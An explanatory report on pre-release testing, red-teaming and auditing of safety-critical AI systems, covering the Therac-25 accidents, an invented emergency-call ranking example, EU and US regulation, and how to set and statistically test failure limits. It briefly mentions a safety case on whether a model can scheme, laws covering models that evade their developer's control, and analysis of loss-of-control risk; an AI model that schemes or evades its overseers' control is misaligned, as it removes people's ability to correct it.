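# Testing, red-teaming and auditing safety-critical AI systems before release, and why embedded design choices are hard to reverse

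## Safety-critical AI systems and the three kinds of check

A safety-critical AI system is a system with an AI component whose failure can cause death, injury or comparably serious harm. Examples include the software that steers an automated car, a program that decides which patients get extra care, and a tool that ranks emergency calls for an ambulance service. The organisation that builds such a system is its developer, and the organisation that puts it to use is its deployer, though one organisation can be both. Before people rely on the system, someone has to gather evidence that it is acceptable, mostly through testing, red-teaming and auditing.

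"The AI" usually means the model, a program that turns inputs into outputs and has in most cases learned to do so from data. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on much more than the model. Definitions of the wider system vary in scope. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines a system as one or more models combined with parts such as a user interface or a content filter. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) uses a much broader definition that includes review procedures, purchasing practices and staff incentives. (AUC is a common score for model performance.) For a release decision, a workable boundary includes the model, the software and hardware around it, the staff who use it and the procedures they follow.

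A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. External reviewers of a safety case from the AI laboratory DeepMind wanted a description of the model, the software wrapped around it, the tools it can reach and the setting in which it runs. Without that description, it is unclear which system the argument covers, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) gives the engineering reason for considering the whole system. In a self-driving car or a drone, information passes from sensors to a perception model, then to planning, then to physical action, and each handover can lose or distort some of it. A high benchmark score for the model therefore does not establish that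 the whole car or drone behaves correctly.

### The Therac-25

The standard example of this mistake involved ordinary software, in the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) put on the market in late 1982. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the United States and Canada, causing deaths and serious injuries. Leveson and Turner (1993) report in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* that the first patient, in Marietta, Georgia, probably received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, compared with about 200 rads in a typical single treatment.

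Leveson and Turner warn against naming a single cause for the Therac-25 accidents, but their account repeatedly describes AECL's decision to give software more of the responsibility for safety and not to duplicate all the hardware protections of earlier machines. On the Therac-6 and the Therac-20, the computer only added convenience to hardware that could work without it. The Therac-20 also had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, which stop a machine when its settings are unsafe. AECL reused parts of the Therac-6 software in the Therac-25. The Therac-20 turned out to contain the same software error that contributed to two deaths in Tyler, Texas, but its interlocks had contained the consequences, so nobody noticed the error until after the Therac-25 accidents. Because the Therac-20's clean record reflected software and interlocks working together, it was rather weak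 evidence about the safety of the software alone.

AECL put most of its testing effort into the assembled machine, but it had no safety analysis of the whole machine that took software errors seriously. Its analysis of March 1983 was a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and it apparently left out programming errors. AECL assigned the event "computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹, or one in a hundred billion, without justification. After the second accident, in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL suspected a faulty switch, redesigned that part and claimed an improvement of at least five orders of magnitude, though it conceded that it could not be certain of the cause. Four more overdoses followed. A recall in 1987 led to extensive design changes, including hardware safeguards against software errors.

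Leveson and Turner concluded that safety is a quality of the system in which software runs, not of the software itself. The Therac-25 story has spread more widely than that lesson. Revisiting the case after thirty years in *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) observed that where engineers still fit hardware backups, software often controls them. Kroll and colleagues recount a similar argument from past use at Boeing, which told regulators that a subsystem's good performance in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for using it in the 737 MAX-8. The subsystem differed in important ways in the new aircraft, Boeing did not tell pilots about the differences, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

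### Hazards and operating conditions

An invented example helps define the remaining terms. An ambulance service uses a system to rank emergency calls. A model assigns each call a provisional rank based on its transcript, a call handler can change that rank, and a dispatcher sends ambulances in order of rank. The service takes 1,000,000 calls a year, including 10,000 that are life-threatening. The failure of interest is a life-threatening call ranked as non-urgent. The EU's AI Act, as reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, lists systems for this purpose as high-risk.

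A general accuracy score is of little help here. A system that ranked every call as non-urgent would correctly classify 990,000 of the 1,000,000 calls as not life-threatening, which is 99% accuracy, but would miss all 10,000 people in mortal danger. A system that missed one life-threatening call in a thousand would fail ten people a year, and those errors would lower its overall accuracy by only 0.001 percentage points.

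A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, defines it more strictly as a system state or set of conditions that *will* lead to a loss when combined with a particular set of worst-case conditions in the environment. In the ambulance example, the hazard is a life-threatening call waiting in the non-urgent queue. Whether the patient dies depends on things outside the ranking, such as whether the caller rings back or an ambulance is free. Machinery engineers use the word a little differently. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) summarises the standard ISO 12100, under which a hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a hot surface, and a hazardous situation arises once a person is exposed to it. The system-state definition suits software better,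 since a ranking program has no such physical source of harm and its designers can act on the state of a queue.

Hazard and failure are also separate ideas, because a system can enter a hazardous state with every part working. Leveson and Thomas (2018) give the example of the Mars Polar Lander in *STPA Handbook*, a guide to a method of hazard analysis. The lander's descent software was supposed to cut the engines as soon as sensors on the landing legs signalled contact with the ground. The sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but the software requirements did not mention it, and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. Inspecting each part against its own requirements would have found nothing wrong.

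A system's operating conditions are the stated users, places, inputs and circumstances for which it is meant to work. Leveson and Thomas give an example of a system used outside them. A car rental company in coastal Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled the rental cars on board. They could not drive ashore, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

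In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposes assessing AI systems against an operational design domain, a concept borrowed from automated driving. This is a written description of the conditions under which a system should behave properly, and it gives assessors a baseline for measuring hazards. Khlaaf argues that general-purpose models lack such a description, and that the number of possible uses then makes their safety intractable to evaluate. An ambulance service can describe its conditions more easily, including which languages its callers speak, how bad a phone line the system must cope with and how many calls arrive in an hour during a heatwave. A good test result does not cover any condition the description leaves out.

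### Built as specified, and fit for its use

Engineers distinguish verification from validation when they check a finished system. Verification is checking whether the developer built the system as specified. Validation is checking whether it is fit for its use, including whether the specification was right. A system can pass verification and fail validation. Kroll and colleagues cite a healthcare model that allocated care to high-risk patients and used past healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care than others with equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated their needs. It could still have passed a check of how well it predicted costs. The developers had worried about bias but did not see that their choice of stand-in hid it.

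A system can do exactly what its owners want and still hurt someone else, so Khlaaf objects to defining "safe" as "does what was intended". Khlaaf gives the example of two requirements for an automated car. The functional requirement is that the car moves into the correct lane for its turn. The safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user travelling at a legal speed to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

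A learned model is hard to verify because there is usually no complete specification to check it against. The road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262 assumes that developers specify a component's safety requirements completely and can then check each step of the design against them. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) raises the question of what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. Nobody can list every arrangement of pixels that counts as a person, which is a large part of why developers train a model on examples.

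The 2018 paper argues that training examples are not a specification, for a reason that still holds. A specification covers a whole class of inputs, possibly an infinite one, including inputs nobody has seen, while a training set covers only its own members. Training pushes the model to agree with those examples, so its agreement with them is no independent check and doesn't show what the model will do with a new input. For example, a developer can collect 200,000 emergency call transcripts with the correct rank attached and still have no rule for how the system should rank a call unlike any of them.

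The gap is only partial, though. Zheng and colleagues accept that the behaviour of learned components is hard to specify completely at the level of the model, and propose shifting the effort to the parts around it, where engineers can state and check requirements. For example, an ambulance service could require that any call in which the handler has ticked "not breathing" goes to the top of the queue, whatever the model proposes. An engineer can verify this rule because it applies to ordinary software. But the approach works only if someone has thought of the rule and the handler has ticked the box. For everything else, the evidence has to come from observing what the system does.

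### How often, by what means, and is it true?

Testing measures how often the system fails. The tester runs the system on cases that resemble real use and counts the failures. Suppose the ambulance service takes a random sample of 5,000 past life-threatening calls and the system ranks 20 of them as non-urgent. That is a rate of 0.4%, or about 40 of the 10,000 life-threatening calls the service receives in a year. The failures may have nothing obvious in common, and the service needs the count because it couldn't tell from any single failure whether to expect 4 such cases a year or 400.

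Red-teaming is a deliberate search for inputs or situations that make a system fail or cause harm. For example, the model might treat "he's finally gone to sleep" as a sign of recovery, even when the caller has just described an overdose. If such a call turns up once in 10,000 life-threatening calls, a random sample of 5,000 of them has roughly a 61% chance of containing none. Even if the sample included one, it would probably add only a single unexplained failure to the count. People who tried forty ways of describing an unconscious patient could find the pattern in an afternoon, but they could not say how common it is, because they picked their cases for being difficult.

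An audit examines a system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria and ends in a reported conclusion. Much of the work is checking whether claims about the system are true. An auditor of the ambulance system might ask for the list of calls behind the 0.4% figure and discover that the developer had first removed every call that needed an interpreter. A tester using the developer's list would reproduce the 0.4% figure exactly. A red team might well make the system fail in Portuguese without learning that the published figure excluded Portuguese speakers.

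The Therac-25 case includes a real finding of this kind. Leveson and Turner report that AECL's quality assurance manager told a meeting of the machine's users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours. When the users pressed him, he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. More testing would not have exposed this error, because it was in the claim about how much testing had been done. It came out because customers asked, and no outside body was responsible for asking at the time. In 1987 J.A. Rawlinson of the Ontario Cancer Institute suggested creating a panel, independent of the manufacturer, to analyse the safety of any new type of accelerator before its first use.

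In practice the three kinds of check overlap. A failure that a red team finds can become a test case, and an auditor may order new tests. The terms also vary between fields. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" to mean confirming any specific claim, such as how much computing power went into training a model. Engineers use the word more narrowly. The paper also grades audits into four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much the auditor has to take on trust.

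Kroll and colleagues are sceptical of much of this activity. They describe red-teaming as a probe for known failure modes, and place model-focused audits among "risk-reduction rituals" that nobody has shown to make outcomes safer. The criticism seems fair when a check covers only the model, but it has less force against a red team that works with real call handlers or an audit that traces a figure back to the records. The whole system is the right thing to examine, though the results are harder to interpret than a model's benchmark score. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that each step from a model to a system to several interacting systems adds sources of variance.

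Early design choices, such as the categories the ambulance system sorts calls into, may become harder to change as more people and other systems depend on them. If this claim of path dependence is right, developers should decide how thoroughly to test each choice before release based partly on how hard it will be to reverse.

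## What the law requires before release

Most AI laws leave testing to the company that builds the system. They differ mainly in whether an outsider must check the company's work before release. Whether a driverless car needs an outside check depends on where the manufacturer wants to sell it. In the EU, a program that ranks emergency calls normally does not need one, and the legal duty to test it does not start until December 2027. Recent US state laws on AI safety address catastrophes involving a few very large models, so they do not apply to a misranked emergency call.

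### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act sets its heaviest testing duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring, border control and the ranking of emergency calls. Annex I lists existing EU product laws, which cover goods such as medical devices, toys and lifts. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product law requires a third-party conformity assessment. A conformity assessment is how a company shows, before sale, that a product meets legal requirements. The Act calls the developer of an AI system the "provider".

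Article 9 requires the provider to manage risk throughout the system's life by identifying foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, taking measures against them, and judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider must also test the system before putting it on the market, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it has defined in advance. The Article sets no numerical limits, so one developer of a call-ranking program could allow one missed life-threatening call in 1,000, and another one in 50. An authority could object that the second limit is too loose for the purpose, but probably only after release.

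Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must state accuracy figures in the instructions for use, make the system resilient to errors and faults, and protect it against attacks such as tampering with the training data. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, confirmed that a system that satisfies the EU's separate cybersecurity law for digital products counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements where the two laws overlap. The amended Act also lets providers of Annex III systems and many regulated products test them in real conditions before sale, subject to safeguards.

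Article 43 determines who checks the provider's work. In the text shown in the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of systems under points 2 to 8 of Annex III use "internal control", without a notified body, which is an outside organisation that a government has designated to assess products. This covers most of Annex III, including the ranking program. Its developer would review its own quality management and technical documentation, then declare that the system complies. Nobody outside the company would have to look at the developer's test on 5,000 past calls before the ambulance service started using the program. The Commission can require notified bodies for these systems too, after considering how well internal control works and how much capacity they have.

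Biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the exception within Annex III. Their providers can choose internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or, where applicable, common specifications. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and the Commission can adopt common specifications. Any other biometric provider must have a notified body assess its system. If neither standards nor common specifications exist when the duties start, every biometric provider will need a notified body. For systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

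A manufacturer that puts AI in a regulated product follows the assessment procedure in that product's own law, with the AI Act's requirements added to the assessment. Under the amended Article 43, adding AI does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to use a notified body. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards, and they can still do so if they also follow standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. If the ranking program also counted as a medical device, its developer would have to follow the medical device procedure.

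A provider can also conclude that its system is not high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems, for example those that perform only a narrow procedural task, but never systems that profile people. The provider makes this judgement itself, documents it and registers the system. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes draft Commission guidelines under which human involvement in a decision would not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class. The ambulance developer therefore could not rely on the call handler's power to change a rank. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of use would not be enough either if the company's marketing promoted them. The Commission had not adopted final guidelines by 20 November 2026.

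None of these high-risk duties applied in late 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Union said it delayed the duties because technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up authorities and assessment arrangements, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. Legal 500 points out that the new dates do not depend on when the standards appear, so companies should not plan on another extension. Article 111(2) sets separate rules for systems already in use.

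The duties on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, started earlier, on 2 August 2025. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable ones. Their developers must evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing, a form of red-teaming. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Article 55 does not itself require an outside evaluator. Developers can rely on an approved code of practice to help show compliance, but following it, unlike following a harmonised standard, does not create a legal presumption that they comply. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

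### Medical devices, aircraft and cars

Older sector rules are often stricter about outside checks. In the EU, notified bodies assess medical devices above the lowest risk class before sale. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews devices itself, although it exempts many low-risk ones. Under the most common FDA route, known as 510(k), the manufacturer must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Such a comparison is weaker the more the two products differ, which was also the problem with Boeing's argument from its military tanker.

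Most of the AI Act does not apply to aircraft and cars. When the Commission writes new aviation rules, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account, but aviation authorities keep their existing certification procedures. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved machinery to a similar arrangement. The Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules, which must apply by 2 August 2028.

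In the EU, an authority must approve a car's design before the manufacturer can sell cars built to it, a process called type approval. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, which were largely written with human drivers in mind. The law firm Sidley reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) plans to ask for public comment on how to assess the safety of automated driving, and expects eventually to identify driving skills that need assessment. A manufacturer can therefore certify an automated car before NHTSA has decided how to assess its driving.

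The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in Congress, would keep self-certification but add a safety case requirement. According to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, NHTSA could set what a safety case must contain and ask to see it, but manufacturers would not need approval in advance. The bill's prospects are uncertain. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* (2026) reports that a House committee left the act out of a large transport bill in the spring, although that bill includes a safety case requirement for autonomous trucks.

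Internationally, a UN forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) sets out what manufacturers must provide:

- an audited safety management system that covers the whole life of the driving system
- test environments, including simulators, that meet strict criteria for credibility
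- evidence from simulation, track tests and real roads that the system poses no unreasonable risk
- monitoring and reporting of how the vehicles perform after release

The driving system must also perform at least as well as a competent human driver. This standard is harder to adjust than a threshold the developer sets itself under Article 9, though authorities still have to decide what counts as competent.

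The forum adopted identical rules under two international agreements. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* reports that under a 1958 agreement, a vehicle produced in one member country can be sold in the others without further controls. The United States, Canada and China belong instead to a 1998 agreement without this mutual recognition, and they would have to write the rules into their own law. UN News reported that the regulation was expected to enter into force about a month after the vote, but the secretary of the responsible UN working group told the news agency AFP that this would happen in January 2027. The secretary's date seems more reliable for the 1958 agreement.

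### Very large models in the United States

Several US states have passed laws on frontier models, meaning the largest general-purpose models. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, was the first. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, the idea behind it is that companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies can check their claims. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups the California and New York laws with parts of the EU's AI Act because all generally require developers to assess their own risks and disclose how they manage them.

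Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year. A large frontier developer is one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Neither California nor New York requires such an audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

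Under the Illinois Act, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the audit's result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must cover whether the developer substantially complied, any material deviations, the developer's internal controls and the audit's methods. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. A company that skips the audit risks a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, those maximums are 0.2% and 0.6% of revenue.

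But the Illinois audit happens once a year rather than before each release, so a developer could release a model in February and be audited in December. The auditor checks compliance with the Act, which largely means checking whether the developer wrote, published and followed its own framework. The Act sets no failure limit and does not expressly give the auditor a right to test the model. Before or at release, the developer has to publish only a transparency report, which summarises its risk assessments and how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators could apparently meet that last requirement by saying so.

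The Act's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes most of the failures that matter for ordinary safety-critical systems. It covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping to create or release a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Harms from separate incidents don't add up under this definition, so a ranking program that failed ten callers a year would never meet it.

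Other states are working out who may act as an auditor. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes three measures from 2026, none of which requires a developer to commission an audit. California's SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards and procedures for independent verifiers, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars unregistered ones from offering or conducting audits. Virginia's HB 797 only directs a legislative commission to study licensing and recommend a bill, which legislators could consider in early 2027. The Coalition campaigns for such laws and advised legislators on several of them, which is a reason to discount its optimism about their effect somewhat.

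At the federal level, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under voluntary agreements. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) lists agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI concentrates on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Hatheway argues that CAISI is not independent of industry influence, partly because it describes itself as industry's main point of contact in government, but does not dispute that its tests may be rigorous.

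The table compares the main regimes as they stood in late 2026.

| Regime | Who must test or assess | Must an outsider check before release? | Legal force and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, most Annex III uses, including emergency-call ranking | Provider | No | Binding from 2 December 2027 |
| EU, biometric systems in Annex III | Provider | Yes, unless the provider has fully applied standards or common specifications and chooses internal control | Binding from 2 December 2027 |
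| EU, AI in Annex I products such as medical devices and lifts | Manufacturer | Depends on the product's own law | AI Act duties binding from 2 August 2028 |
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developer | No | Binding since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| US, medical devices | Manufacturer | Yes, by the FDA, unless the device is exempt | Binding now |
| UN automated-driving rules, 1958 agreement | Manufacturer | Yes, by an approval authority | Expected in force January 2027 |
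| US, cars | Manufacturer | No | Binding now, by self-certification |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developer | No | Binding now |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developer | No | Binding from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developer | No, but an annual audit of large developers | In effect from 1 January 2027, audits from 1 January 2028 |
| US, CAISI agreements | CAISI and the developer | No | Voluntary |

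### The argument over compulsory outside checks

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, collected arguments on both sides when it consulted on AI accountability. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) supports legal requirements for independent evaluation "where warranted", to check false claims and risky AI. One commenter, Farley, argued that the market does little to encourage good audits and may reward lax ones, since the company being audited chooses the auditor and wants to pass. Another, Protofect, said companies had little incentive to commission outside audits unless the law or their customers required them. The research organisation GovAI wanted outside audits of general-purpose models, and of their developers' governance, both before and after release.

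Opponents first objected to the cost of an audit, which the US Chamber of Commerce's technology centre estimated at hundreds of thousands of dollars. That could be a serious burden for a small company selling software to ambulance services. The objection is weak for the developers that Illinois covers, because even a $500,000 audit would cost them less than 0.1% of annual revenue. The NTIA listed ways to reduce the expense, such as building on a company's internal checks or letting auditors run specific queries on a dataset without obtaining all of it. Cost seems a better reason to match checks to the risk than to have no compulsory checks.

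The lack of standards is a harder problem. HRPA, commenting on AI in employment, argued that mature and accepted standards for assessing bias and fairness did not yet exist. TechNet, a technology industry group, called compulsory outside audits premature. Without agreed criteria, an auditor may have little to judge a company against except the company's own promises, and the Illinois audit comes close to this. But missing standards also make self-assessment harder, because a company checking its own system still has to know what "appropriate" accuracy means. The EU postponed its high-risk rules partly because standards were late, even though most Annex III providers would have been assessing themselves.

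Some commenters preferred duties that companies could carry out internally. BSA, a software industry group, supported mandatory impact assessments by developers and deployers. OpenAI thought voluntary commitments should be enough on some issues, including testing before release. Internal assessment is cheaper, and internal assessors know the system better than outsiders do. But they may also share the developer's mistaken assumptions, as AECL's engineers did when they left software errors out of the Therac-25's fault tree.

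There may also be too few people to do the work. Hatheway writes that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Hatheway sees this as a reason to fund independent research institutes with their own computing power, not to accept self-assessment. Outside evaluators still depend on developers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, gets access to models before release from OpenAI and Anthropic, and computing credits from the laboratories it works with. A legal duty to hire an auditor would create demand for more such organisations, but people with the right skills would take longer to appear. Until they did, companies might buy audits from whoever was available.

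Legislators also have to decide when to act. The Carnegie report warns that governments can entrench ineffective policies if they act too early, and leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. According to the report, California's first decisions about SB 53, such as which companies to cover and how much detail to demand, are likely to shape how the state manages AI risk for years.

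## Setting a failure limit and testing against it

The AI Act leaves the developer of a high-risk system to choose the thresholds it tests against. One such threshold is a failure limit, the highest rate of a named failure that the developer and deployer will accept. To choose it, they have to work out what can go wrong, under what conditions, and what harm it would cause. A stricter limit requires more testing, and some limits are so strict that no affordable test could show that a system meets them.

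### Listing what can go wrong

A fault tree for the ambulance service would start from the hazard of a life-threatening call in the non-urgent queue. That happens when the model ranks the call too low and the call handler does not correct the rank. Suppose the model ranks 1 in 100 life-threatening calls too low, and handlers working alone fail to recognise 1 in 10. If the two errors were independent, 1 in 1,000 life-threatening calls would end up in the non-urgent queue.

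They are probably related, though, because a caller who describes a heart attack as bad indigestion could mislead both the model and the handler. If handlers miss half of the calls that the model misses, the combined rate is 1 in 200, five times worse. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes the same effect in separately written programs that do the same job. An input that makes one program fail is likely to be hard, so the other is more likely to fail on it too. A fault tree also contains only the events its authors thought of, which was the weakness of AECL's tree for the Therac-25.

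System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, is a more systematic way to search. As *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) sets out, the analyst models who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback comes back. The analyst then looks for unsafe control actions, which are instructions that would lead to a hazard in some context, and works out how each could come about. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists four possibilities to consider for every control action. If the action is assigning a rank to a call, they might look like this:

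- The system gives no rank, because the transcription has failed, and the call never enters the queue.
- The system gives the wrong rank.
- The system gives the right rank too late, after the dispatcher has sent the last free ambulance elsewhere.
- The system keeps a rank for too long, so a call stays non-urgent while the patient gets worse.

An accuracy test on past transcripts would detect only the wrong rank. The service can use STPA to decide what to measure, but not to estimate how likely any of these failures is. Researchers have recently begun applying STPA to the most capable general-purpose models. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives a requirement that safeguards always match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities. An operator could violate that requirement just by installing a more capable model.

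### Stating the conditions and ranking the harms

A limit only makes sense with the operating conditions it covers. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that a claim of dependability has to be explicit, because no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions. Littlewood and Strigini add that a product's reliability depends on its environment, and that when they wrote, there was no method for using a figure measured in one environment to predict reliability in another. The ambulance service might specify that the limit covers calls in English or through an interpreter, from anywhere in its area, at up to 300 calls an hour.

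The failure limit also needs a suitable unit. Littlewood and Strigini suggest a failure rate over time for a system that continuously controls something dangerous, and a probability of failure on demand for one that acts only when needed, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown. For flight controls, they think a rate per flight may be more sensible than a rate per hour, because take-off and landing are the most dangerous parts. The ambulance service cares about patients, so it could count failures per life-threatening call.

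Ranking the harms shows which failures need the strictest limits. Missing a cardiac arrest is worse than sending an ambulance too soon to a sprained ankle, so the limit on false alarms can be much looser than the limit on missed emergencies. The service still needs both, because a program that ranked every call as life-threatening would never miss an emergency. Even if the program ranked just 5% of the 990,000 calls that aren't life-threatening as if they were, it would create 49,500 false emergencies a year, against 10,000 real ones, and ambulances would reach the real ones later.

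### An absolute limit or "better than current practice"

Suppose handlers now miss 1 in 200 life-threatening calls, or 50 a year. An absolute limit of 1 in 1,000 would allow 10 a year. A program that missed 1 in 400 would exceed this limit but halve the number of missed calls.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* argues that if driverless cars are already better drivers than people, holding them back until they are nearly perfect means accepting crashes they could have prevented. RAND also expects wider use to bring safety gains faster, as the cars learn from more miles. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk.

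But current practice can be a low standard. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study of driverless crashes, points out that human crash rates include impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers. A car with a lower rate is therefore not necessarily "safe". An average can also hide a change in who gets hurt. A program that missed 20 life-threatening calls a year would beat the handlers' 50 even if all 20 callers spoke Portuguese. The comparison also requires the service to know how often its handlers miss emergencies now, counted in the same way.

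I expect most services will need both an absolute limit, which caps the harm, and a comparison with current practice, which shows whether the change is worth making.

 

A developer who meets the limit may still have to reduce the risk further. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, discusses the principle that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable. Under that principle, a service whose program missed 8 calls a year would still have to make a cheap change that prevented 3 of them. Ashmore argues that measuring software reliability, where possible, can reveal such opportunities, which a developer who merely follows a standard may overlook.

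### How many calls it takes

Suppose the service chooses a limit of 1 in 1,000 and wants to test it on past life-threatening calls. A program with a failure rate of *p* handles one call correctly with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent calls in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The service wants a program that sits exactly at the limit to have no more than a 5% chance of passing:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

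Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*). The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so *n* is about 3/*p*. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, the exact minimum is 2,995 life-threatening calls without a failure.

Here, "95% confidence" means that a program with a failure rate at or above the limit would pass no more than one such test in twenty. It does not mean that the program has a 95% chance of being safe. Testing to 50% confidence would need only 693 calls, but a program exactly at the limit would pass half the time.

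A zero-failure test also rejects many good programs. A program that misses 1 call in 10,000, a tenth of the limit, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 calls and being rejected. Allowing one failure raises the number of calls to about 4,740 and cuts the chance of rejection to 8%. The service has to choose between these tests before testing starts. If it plans for 2,995 calls, sees one failure and then extends the test to 4,740, a program at the limit passes about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

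Only 1% of calls are life-threatening, so the service would have to go through about 300,000 unselected calls, or nearly four months of traffic, to find 2,995 life-threatening ones. Clinicians also have to establish the right rank for each call. If 1 in every 500 test cases were a non-urgent call they had wrongly marked as life-threatening, a perfect program would appear to fail about six times.

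Testing the same limit for a small group takes far more calls. Suppose 2% of calls come from speakers of one language, and the share that is life-threatening is the same as for other callers. Proving the limit for this group would take about 15 million unselected calls, or 15 years of traffic. The service gets only 200 life-threatening calls a year from the group, and 200 without a failure support a limit of about 1 in 67. It therefore has to collect cases deliberately, for example from ambulance services in areas where more people speak the language. It should report those results separately, because adding them to the main sample would distort the overall rate.

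### When the sums mislead

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and representative of real use, and that the system stays the same. The cases are not independent if forty people ring about the same motorway crash. If the 2,995 calls came from only 600 incidents, and the program treated all calls about an incident alike, the test would contain only 600 independent cases and support a limit of about 1 in 200. The service can avoid this by sampling one call per incident.

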